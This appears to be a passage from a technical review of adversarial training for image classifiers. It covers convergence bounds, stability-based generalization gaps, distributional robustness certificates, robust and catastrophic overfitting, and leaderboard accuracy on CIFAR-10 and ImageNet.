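Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, start with the Perceptron, a classical algorithm for linear classifiers. Their version attacks one example at a time and updates the weights only if the attack succeeds, by adding y times the attacked input. If clean inputs have length at most 1, each update increases the weights' component along the best separating direction by at least M − ε, and increases their squared length by at most (1 + ε)². After K updates, the component is at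 least K(M − ε) and the length is at most √K(1 + ε). A component cannot exceed the length, so

K ≤ ((1 + ε)/(M − ε))²

With M = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most 121 updates, however many examples there are. It then classifies every attacked training input correctly.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that the robust loss after t full-batch steps of size η is of order ln²t/((M − ε)²ηt). This is much faster than the usual 1/√t for convex losses with kinks. Under a Euclidean attack, the robust loss has a kink only at θ = 0, and they show that the weights soon move away from that point and stay away. In the example above, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 8 million steps. For SGD with one example per step, the average of the weights achieves a similar rate with high probability. If Φ falls to (ln 2)/n, then no example's worst-case loss exceeds ln 2, and the classifier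 resists every allowed attack on the training set.

Training on clean data eventually finds the same kind of classifier, but it can take far longer. Consider a single input (1, 0) with label 1, starting weights (0, 10) and steps of size 1. Clean gradients never change the second weight, and the first grows only like ln t. For a margin of 0.8, the first weight must reach 13.3, which takes about e^13.3, or 620,000, steps. With an attack of radius 0.8, each step also shrinks the second weight, and training reaches this margin in ten steps. (The printed theorem puts the clean time above e⁵⁰ steps here, which is far too high, but the exponential dependence on the starting weight is correct.)

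Gradient steps matter as much as the attacked examples. Charles and colleagues prove that the margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in d if each round, instead of taking gradient steps, adds the attacked inputs to the dataset and refits with an arbitrary hyperplane that separates everything collected so far. Full retraining also causes the cycles in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues), where each round uses only the latest attack.

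*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) extends the margin argument to two-layer networks of any width with the leaky ReLU activation max(az, z), with slope a between 0 and 1. SGD draws a fresh example at every step, so the theorem bounds error on new data directly. When a = 1, which makes the network linear, about 128(B + ε)²/((M − ε)²ζ²) steps are enough for some iterate to have an expected robust error of at most 2ζ, where B bounds the length of the inputs. With B = 1 and the same M and ε, guaranteeing an error of at most 2% takes about 155 million examples.

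For nonlinear networks, the guarantee is much weaker than it appears because it counts only confident errors, in which the attack pushes the score for the correct label below −2(1 − a)ε. The network's two weight layers each have length 1, so moving the input by ε changes the score by at most ε. If a is 1/2 or less, as with the common slope of 0.01, no attack can push a correctly classified input past the threshold, and the theorem covers only inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack.

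The table compares these guarantees, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Source | Model and width | Data assumption | Steps | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Deep ReLU, width R⁹H¹⁶/ζ⁷ and d² | Unit-length inputs, no overlap between classes under attack | R²H²/ζ² | Full-batch with projection | Loss under training attack within ζ of the best nearby robust loss |
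| Gao and colleagues | Two-layer smooth, width R⁴/ζ² | A robust fit exists near the starting weights | R²/ζ² | Full-batch | Loss under training attack below ζ |
| *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* | Two-layer ReLU, width polynomial in d and (n/ζ)^(1/s) | Well-separated inputs | Polynomial | Full-batch | Low loss under training attack |
| Charles and colleagues | Linear | Margin above ε | 1/((M − ε)³ζ) | Full-batch or SGD | Robust training loss below ζ |
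| Mianjy and Arora | Two-layer leaky ReLU, any width | Margin above ε | 1/((M − ε)²a²ζ²) | SGD | Few confident errors on new data |

### When the highest loss is not an error

Low robust loss implies low robust error on the training set. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, so if the average robust loss is Φ, allowed perturbations can cause errors on at most a fraction Φ/ln 2 of the training images. For a robust loss of 0.1, this is about 14%.

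The weakness is on the attacker's side. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues, among them Cevher, point out that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error, even if another perturbation does. A version of their example has ten classes and two possible perturbations:

- Perturbation A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The network is still right, and the loss is 2.21.
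- Perturbation B gives the correct class 0.49 and another class 0.51. The network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects A and misses the error at B. Training then lowers the loss at A, which is not guaranteed to correct that error.

Robey and colleagues add that the worst-case loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this requires the number of classes to grow. With K classes, a correctly classified input gives the correct class a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss is at most ln K. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the highest-loss perturbation can fail to cause an error when another perturbation does only if the highest loss is between 0.69 and 2.30. Above 2.30, the highest-loss perturbation always causes an error. With two classes, the range is empty. The ten-class range still matters for training because a network that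 starts by guessing uniformly has a loss of 2.30, which must pass through this range as it falls.

Their remedy is to give the two sides different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximizes the logit of j minus the logit of the correct class, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. A positive difference means the perturbation causes an error. If the largest possible difference is negative, no allowed perturbation can cause one. In the example, the difference is −0.10 at A and 0.04 at B, so this attack chooses B. Training still minimizes cross-entropy at the chosen input, because cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the attacker does not maximize cross-entropy.

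The resulting algorithm, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), runs a separate gradient attack for each wrong class, so it needs nine runs per image on CIFAR-10. BETA matched AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, and networks trained with it did not lose robust test accuracy late in training. The argument for BETA assumes exact maximization, but the logit difference of a deep network is generally not concave in the input, so BETA can also miss an error.

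With the new objective, the convergence theorems for robust training also no longer give useful guarantees. Danskin's theorem does not apply, because BETA's perturbation need not maximize the loss being differentiated. The theorem for SGD with a global attack has a floor of 4ℓδ, which is too large to be useful here because choosing B over A leaves a loss gap of δ = 1.49.

Mianjy and Arora address the same mismatch for binary classification by reflecting the attacker's loss. If z is the score for the correct label, the attack maximizes −log(1 + eᶻ) instead of log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both functions fall as z rises, so the same perturbation maximizes both, and reflection doesn't change the result of an exact attack. It helps the analysis because, for a linear classifier, the usual loss is convex in the input while the reflected loss is concave, so gradient ascent on the reflected loss provably approaches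 its maximum. In their experiments, reflection had no significant effect on test performance.

### From training images to new ones

One way to bound the loss on new images is to bound how much a single training example can affect the result. Let φ(θ; z) be the worst-case loss on example z. A randomized training algorithm is b-uniformly stable if replacing any one example changes the expected worst-case loss on any z by at most b.

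Stability bounds the expected gap between test and training loss by b. Suppose we replace the i-th training example with a fresh example z and train again. The new network has trained on z and the old one has not, but the two situations are otherwise statistically identical. The old network's loss on z is therefore a test loss and the new network's is a training loss, and by stability they differ by at most b on average.

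Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to SGD on the robust loss without assuming strong concavity. Let G bound the length of the weight gradient, and let J = 2εL_θx be the bound from Liu and colleagues on how far the gradient of the robust loss can jump. Suppose that φ is convex in the weights. Run SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same random choices and a small enough step size η. At each step, one of two things happens:

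- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. For a smooth convex loss, a gradient step cannot move the two sets of weights apart. With jumps in the gradient, it can increase their distance by up to ηJ.
- With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2ηG.

The expected distance after T steps is therefore at most ηT(J + 2G/n). The loss changes at most G times as fast as the weights, so

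expected test loss − expected training loss ≤ GηT (J + 2G/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the training set grows. If n = 50,000, G = 3, L_θx = 5 and ε = 8/255, then J = 0.31. After 47,000 steps with η = 0.01, the second term is 0.17 and the first is about 440, so the bound is useless for a loss that starts near 2.3.

With the robust loss |θ|, the kink at zero can drive two runs apart. If the weights are 0.01 and −0.01 and the step size η is 0.1, one step moves them to −0.09 and 0.09, so their distance grows from 0.02 to 0.18. The next step brings them back to 0.01 and −0.01. Such expansions therefore need not accumulate, but the bound is derived by assuming the worst-case expansion at every step.

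Xiao and colleagues also construct convex losses for which the distance between the weights grows at least like ηJ√T + GηT/n. The term with J grows like √T in this lower bound but like T in the upper bound. An older upper bound by Xing and colleagues, for any convex loss with bounded gradients, has G²η√T in place of GJηT. It does not depend on the attack radius ε, so it does not improve as ε goes to zero. But it is the smaller of the two upper bounds once T exceeds about (G/J)², which is only 91 steps in the example.

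The two runs are also identical until they draw the example that differs. If T is much smaller than n, they probably never draw it, and the first term is much larger than the actual gap. This does not help in practice, since adversarial training usually makes many passes over the data.

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over the training set and the replacement instead of taking the worst case. For a convex loss, a constant step size and a single pass through the data, their bound is

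GJηT + (2GηT/n)(2.41σ + 2√(JG)) + 4G√(ηrT)/n

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradients, and r is the robust loss on the population at the starting weights minus its minimum. Less noisy data and a better starting point lower the bound, but the refinement leaves the first term unchanged. With σ = 1, r = 2.3, T = 50,000 and the other constants as before, the remaining terms add up to 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the corresponding term of Xiao and colleagues. The first term, which both bounds share, is about 470. Without an attack, J is zero and the refined bound is the lower of the two, at 0.15.

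For nonconvex losses, Wang, Liu and Gao use steps that shrink like 1/t and replace the worst-case smoothness constant with a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting weights. They report a gap that shrinks as a power of n after one pass, but this rate holds only without an attack. If J is positive, the jump term contributes a factor that grows with n and exactly cancels the improvement.

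### More steps lower one bound and raise the other

Training for longer reduces the bound on the training loss but increases the bound on the gap between test and training loss. For a convex robust loss, let D be the distance from the starting weights to a minimizer. Xiao and colleagues add the two bounds:

D²/(ηT) + G²η + GηT (J + 2G/n)

The table evaluates them for D = 1 and η = 0.01, with the other constants as before.

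| Steps | Training bound | Stability bound with attack | Stability bound without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 9.4 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 94 | 0.04 |

The sum is smallest at T = D/(η√(GJ + 2G²/n)). Its minimum is 2.03 at about 100 steps with the attack, and 0.13 at about 5,300 steps without it. In theory, adversarial training should therefore stop much earlier. Averaging the weights over the run halves the stability bound without changing the training bound.

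Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why robust test accuracy often falls late in training. This is plausible, but the bounds do not prove it. The gap can stay small even if its upper bound grows with T, and their lower bound is on the distance between two sets of weights, which can be far apart and still have the same test loss.

If the loss is strongly convex in the weights, with constant μ_θ, each step pulls the two runs together and the stability bound stops growing with T. The bound becomes GJ/μ_θ + 2G²/(μ_θn), where the term with J still does not shrink as n grows. Adding a squared penalty on the weights makes a convex loss strongly convex.

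### A certificate for any weights

Sinha and colleagues avoid the trade-off by bounding the worst-case loss of whatever weights training produces. As before, the budget ρ limits the average cost of turning the data distribution P₀ into another distribution P. With the cost c(x', x) = ½‖x' − x‖², a budget of ρ = 0.005 lets the adversary move every image by 0.1, or one image in a hundred by 1.

Recall that φ_γ(θ; x) is the largest value of f(θ, x') − γc(x', x) over all x'. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

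max { E_P[f] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ) + sampling term

The main step of the proof uses the definition of φ_γ, which implies that moving x to x' gives a loss of at most φ_γ(θ; x) + γc(x', x). Averaging this bound over all the moves shows that the adversary's average loss is at most E[φ_γ] + γρ. The sampling term bounds the difference between the population average of φ_γ and its average over the training set.

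The inequality holds for all weights, budgets and penalties at once, so it applies even if the weights depend on the training data or are not a stationary point. A random network also gets a valid certificate, but its bound is high because its penalized loss is high, and training is needed only to lower that bound.

An attack that stops short of the maximum underestimates φ_γ, so the certificate may be too low to be a valid bound. If γ exceeds L_xx, the penalized problem is strongly concave and gradient ascent can get as close to the maximum as desired. If the gradient of the penalized loss at the attacked input has length g, the remaining loss gap is at most g²/(2(γ − L_xx)), and adding this amount to the certificate keeps it valid. On MNIST, strong concavity failed at a small share of the training images, so the certificate for that network depends partly on attacks that are not guaranteed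 to get close to the maximum.

The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations that solve the penalized problem on the training set. For this value of ρ, the worst-case loss on the training distribution equals γρ plus the penalized training loss. In plots for synthetic data and MNIST, the certificate stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss, and on the synthetic data it was almost tight near this ρ.

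Those plots omit the sampling term, which matters for large networks because it grows like the square root of the ratio of weights to n. For ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, that is about √220, or 15, before constants. Sinha and colleagues warn that the term may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest averaging φ_γ over a set of labelled test images instead, which bounds the worst-case loss on those particular images without a sampling term.

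The condition on γ also limits the certificate to small perturbations. Allowing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to move by 8/255 requires a ρ of about 1.5. If L_xx = 10, γ must exceed 10, so γρ alone exceeds 15. To certify a robust error below 50%, the whole bound must be below half of ln 2, or about 0.35. Even if the penalized loss is zero, this limits the radius to about 1.2/255.

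## Measured robustness compared with the theorems

The convergence theorems bound the gradient of the robust loss on the training set, but most experiments report accuracy on attacked test images. These experiments can therefore check only the direction of a prediction, such as whether training longer or with more accurate attacks helps. The measured accuracy also depends on the attack used in testing.

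### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An image that survives one attack may still be misclassified under another perturbation, so accuracy under a single attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Adding more attacks can lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested the same networks against several attacks based on APGD, a part of AutoAttack that works like PGD but adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a 28-layer wide residual network (WRN-28-10) classified 70.28% of test images correctly when APGD maximized cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 67.29% when the attack instead pushed each image towards several wrong classes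 in turn, which took seven times as long.

The difference between these two attacks was about 3 points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 6 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). This pattern fits the argument of Robey and colleagues that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error, because the range of losses where this can happen widens with the number of classes. Other factors matter too, since the difference was about 4 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that has ten classes, like CIFAR-10.

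Evaluating with a weak attack can reverse the ranking of two defenses. Jia and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a 34-layer wide network. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, reached 59.54% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 55.08% for ordinary PGD training. Under the stronger AutoAttack, GAIRAT dropped to 40.30% and PGD training to 51.69%.

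AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Bunzel lists 44.78% as the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked that model with two versions of APGD, each restarted five times, and measured 44.31%. The difference is about 47 of the 10,000 test images.

### Accurate attacks late, weak attacks early

Wang and colleagues' theorem has a floor proportional to the attack error δ, so more accurate attacks should help. They tested this in 2019 with an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using FOSC to measure attack error. When they sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss, so FOSC tracks attack strength.

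They then trained networks against 20-step attacks with different step sizes. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks and the last-epoch FOSC values most concentrated near zero. The losses had almost the same distribution for every step size. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40, with a step size of ε/6, changed neither FOSC nor robustness much. Both results agree with the bound, since robustness improved when δ fell and changed little when δ was nearly constant.

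At epoch 10, standard PGD training had much lower FOSC values than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues replaced the attack in the first 20 epochs with the weaker, single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This made the final network more robust and the later attacks more accurate, with the share of FOSC values below 0.1 rising from under 30% to over 35%. The theorem takes the attack error as given, so it cannot be used to predict that weak attacks at one stage will improve attacks at another.

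Their dynamic schedule, which gradually lowers the FOSC threshold, builds on this finding. The table compares it with standard training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack maximizes a difference between logits instead of cross-entropy.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
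| WideResNet | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the WideResNet, the gain is 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under C&W, so much of it depends on the test attack. Jia and colleagues later reported 55.08% for PGD training with early stopping, over nine points above the 45.8% in the table. Differences in training settings therefore mattered more than the attack schedule.

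Jia and colleagues' learned attack strategy moved from easy to hard attacks without being instructed to. Early in training, the strategy network chose perturbation radii throughout its permitted range of 3/255 to 15/255, and later it mostly chose large ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.58% with the learned strategy, compared with 51.69% for early-stopped PGD training. This is weak evidence about attack error, though, because attacks with radii above 8/255 solve a different problem.

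Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation radii. During the first 2,000 updates, larger radii gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly. Increasing the radius gradually to 8/255 raised accuracy under 100-step APGD from 42.7% to 44.3%. Starting with a small radius may help because solving an easier problem first leads to better weights from which to solve the full problem.

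### Where the proof applies

Sinha and colleagues compared WRM, their penalized method, with three methods that lack its guarantee: FGSM-style training, an iterated version of it, and PGD training. All four methods trained the same convolutional network, with smooth ELU activations, on MNIST against Euclidean perturbations. The three competing methods used a perturbation radius equal to the root-mean-square size of WRM's perturbations. Every network classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, so the comparison depends on accuracy under attack.

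WRM made fewer errors than the other methods under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. The theorem's main assumption, strong concavity, nearly held in this experiment. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty, the assumption failed more often and the methods performed more similarly. WRM matched or beat the other methods for imperceptible perturbations but did worse for large ones.

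This pattern matches the range in which the theorem applies, but it does not prove that convergence caused the advantage. The penalty could also explain the advantage, since it does not hold the perturbations of all images to the same size limit. Some comparisons at large radii also put WRM at a disadvantage, because it was trained against Euclidean perturbations and its competitors against maximum-norm perturbations.

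In a smaller experiment, Sinha and colleagues changed only the activation function. They generated points in a plane, labelled them by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, and used WRM to train networks with hidden layers of four and two units and either ELU or ReLU. The ELU network, for which the attack problem was strongly concave at the training points, learned an evenly rounded boundary, while the ReLU network learned a lopsided one. This visual comparison of tiny networks is only weak evidence about larger image classifiers. DDi, another method with theoretical support, did worse than PGD training on standard networks with ReLU and batch normalization, which DDi's theory does not cover.

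### Robust overfitting

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting in 2020: as adversarial training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set but peaks and then declines on test images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also describes training loss improving while test performance worsens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 training at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and finds that the decline is more severe at large radii and fairly mild at 2/255.

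None of this contradicts the convergence theorems, which concern only the training loss. The stability bounds agree qualitatively with the decline, since their jump term grows with the number of steps and is four times as large at 8/255 as at 2/255. But the bounds are far too large to predict the size of the decline, and the version evaluated earlier assumes a loss that is convex in the weights.

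Nor does the decline mean that training has reached a stationary point. Liu and colleagues prove that, after enough SGD steps with bounded variance, the gradient of the robust loss is longer than cεL_θx with probability below

4/(c² − 2c + 4), for c ≥ 2

At c = 4 this is one third. For a fixed c, the length threshold is proportional to ε, so the theorem allows longer gradients at larger radii. This agrees with the long minibatch gradients measured late in training. The loss also curved more sharply around the final weights when the radius was larger. However, the theorem assumes smooth gradients, which ReLU networks do not have.

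*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to sharp loss landscapes and memorization of non-robust examples as the main suspected causes of robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that networks stop using features shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, help identify both cars and trucks, but using them also raises the score of the wrong vehicle class. A network can therefore lower its training loss by relying on features specific to one class, even if this makes it less robust on new images.

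Early stopping and weight averaging both reduce the problem. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares fast adversarial training methods under one protocol, and Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. The protocol already includes a form of early stopping, because it keeps the weights with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, so averaging seems to add about six points beyond early stopping. The theorems for nonconvex losses do not cover the averaged weights.

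### The sudden collapse of single-step training

Single-step training replaces the PGD attack with a single-step attack such as FGSM, which saves most of the computation. It can fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the single-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD.

FGSM can miss the worst perturbation even when the input is a single pixel. Suppose the perturbation u ranges from −1 to 1 and the loss is u − u². The slope at the clean input u = 0 is 1, so FGSM moves to u = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as before the attack. The worst perturbation is u = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25. The loss is strongly concave in u, so the convergence theorem can still apply, but only with a large attack error. Computing FOSC would reveal the failure, since it is 2 at u = 1, but FGSM training does not include this check.

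When Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images collapsed from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Most of the fall happened within 100 minibatches, as the more frequent checkpoints in the table show. In the table, a cosine of 1 means the FGSM and PGD perturbations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Measurement | Before | 100 minibatches later |
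|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was still 86%, so even a multi-step attack may not reveal the failure if it is too weak.

The training loss was also a poor indicator of the collapse in robustness. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average to the current weights, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% on any path. On the paths that ended after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

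This is the danger of training against a fixed attack algorithm. The theorem for SGD with approximate attacks also allows this outcome, because a large attack error gives a large floor in its convergence bound.

Several accounts from 2025 and 2026 try to explain why networks reach this state:

- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to input gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero slope by the same amount, so it follows such a gradient poorly. If 31 of 3,072 colour values have equal, large slopes and the rest have tiny ones, the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is only about 0.1.
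- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. The network learns to recognize the perturbation as a trigger, which helps it resist the training attack but not other perturbations.
- Pan describes it as a drift of the weights in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct it.

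These accounts are compatible because a network that recognizes the training attack could have both concentrated gradients and an almost unchanged training loss. None of them proves when a collapse must occur.

Pan's mathematical argument for why averaging the weights helps is flawed because it treats the average of random drift as shrinking over time, whereas the average of a random walk grows, as the walk itself does. Averaging helps partly by delaying the effect of a collapse. Each new set of weights makes up only 0.05% of the running average, so 100 minibatches after a collapse, the collapsed weights make up about 5% of it. Delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the collapsed weights would make up most of the average after 2,000 minibatches, yet in seven of 11 collapsed benchmark runs the average stayed robust until training ended.

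*SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies by strategy, such as random starting points, regularization and adaptive step sizes. Pan's method combines a random start with penalties on the difference between the network's logits on clean and attacked images. It also resets the weights to their running average if PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured under the benchmark's protocol.

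| Training method | Attack steps | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | 37.28% |
| PGD | Several | 44.33% |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | One | 49.62% |
| Pan | One | 50.45% |
| PGD with weight averaging | Several | 50.49% |

Because the protocol keeps the best weights, not the last ones, the FGSM figure is not near zero. Pan's method took 1.05 hours to train, compared with about two hours for PGD. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. But a reset occurred in only one of the latter runs, and zero collapses in four is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Final accuracy also depended on the timing of resets. In the run that needed them, it was 50.61% with a threshold of eight points and 7.94% with a threshold of ten.

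The penalties may explain the strong single-step results by making the network respond more linearly to perturbations. One sign step would then be almost exact, and δ would stay small even though the attack takes little compute. This explanation is more likely than the alternative, that attack error matters little.

### Current results and what raised them

In Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the RobustBench leaderboard, the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28% at a perturbation radius of 8/255. On ImageNet it is 62.12% at 4/255, for a large Swin transformer that classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly. The two accuracies are not directly comparable because the ImageNet radius is half as large. The newest leaderboard entries date from 2024, so better unlisted results may exist.

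RobustBench gives 59.53% for a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, which also used unlabelled images in training. The increase since then is almost 16 points. Comparisons between similar models give a rough idea of where such gains come from:

- **Data.** Jia and colleagues list a WRN-70-16, a 70-layer wide network, that reached 57.20% without extra images. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured its accuracy at about 70.7%. The difference is over 13 points, although other parts of the training changed too.
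- **Scale.** With the same training method and diffusion-generated images, the smaller WRN-28-10 reached about 67.3%. Moving to the larger network therefore added about 3.4 points.
- **Architecture.** On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 leaderboard models used no additional data, so architecture and training methods probably account for most of the progress there. Liu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was slightly more robust than VGG, an older convolutional design, despite having fewer weights.
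- **Changes to the weights during training.** Besides weight averaging, adversarial weight perturbation trains against small harmful changes to the weights as well as to the images. In Jia and colleagues' comparison on a WRN-34-10, it raised accuracy from 51.69% to 53.90%.
- **Processing after training.** The leading models on both datasets use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse reached 44.31% in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, against 42.67% for a similar network without it.

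These gains cannot be added together, because the comparisons use different networks and training methods. Weight averaging comes closest to a change of optimizer. None of the comparisons includes the minimax methods with the best guarantees, such as Smoothed-AGDA, so the results do not show whether a better convergence rate would produce a more robust image classifier.

### Predictions and observations

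The table sets the main predictions beside the experiments. Agreement in direction is weak support for a theorem when its assumptions fail.

| Prediction | Observation | Did the assumptions hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller attack error lowers the floor | Accurate attacks late in training went with higher robustness, but weak attacks early on also helped | No. The networks used max-pooling and batch normalization |
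| Penalized training converges if the penalty is large enough | WRM matched or beat other methods for imperceptible perturbations and did worse for large ones | Nearly, for small perturbations: strong concavity held for 98% of training images. It failed more often with a smaller penalty |
| Gradients may stay larger when the radius is larger | Minibatch gradients late in training grew with the radius | No. ReLU networks are not smooth, and the measurements include sampling noise |
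| Longer training raises the bound on the gap between training and test loss, especially at large radii | Robust test accuracy fell late in training, more so at large radii | No. The bound assumes a convex loss |
| A large attack error permits a high robust loss at the end of training | FGSM training lost nearly all robustness to PGD while its training loss barely changed | No. The attack problem for a ReLU network is not strongly concave |
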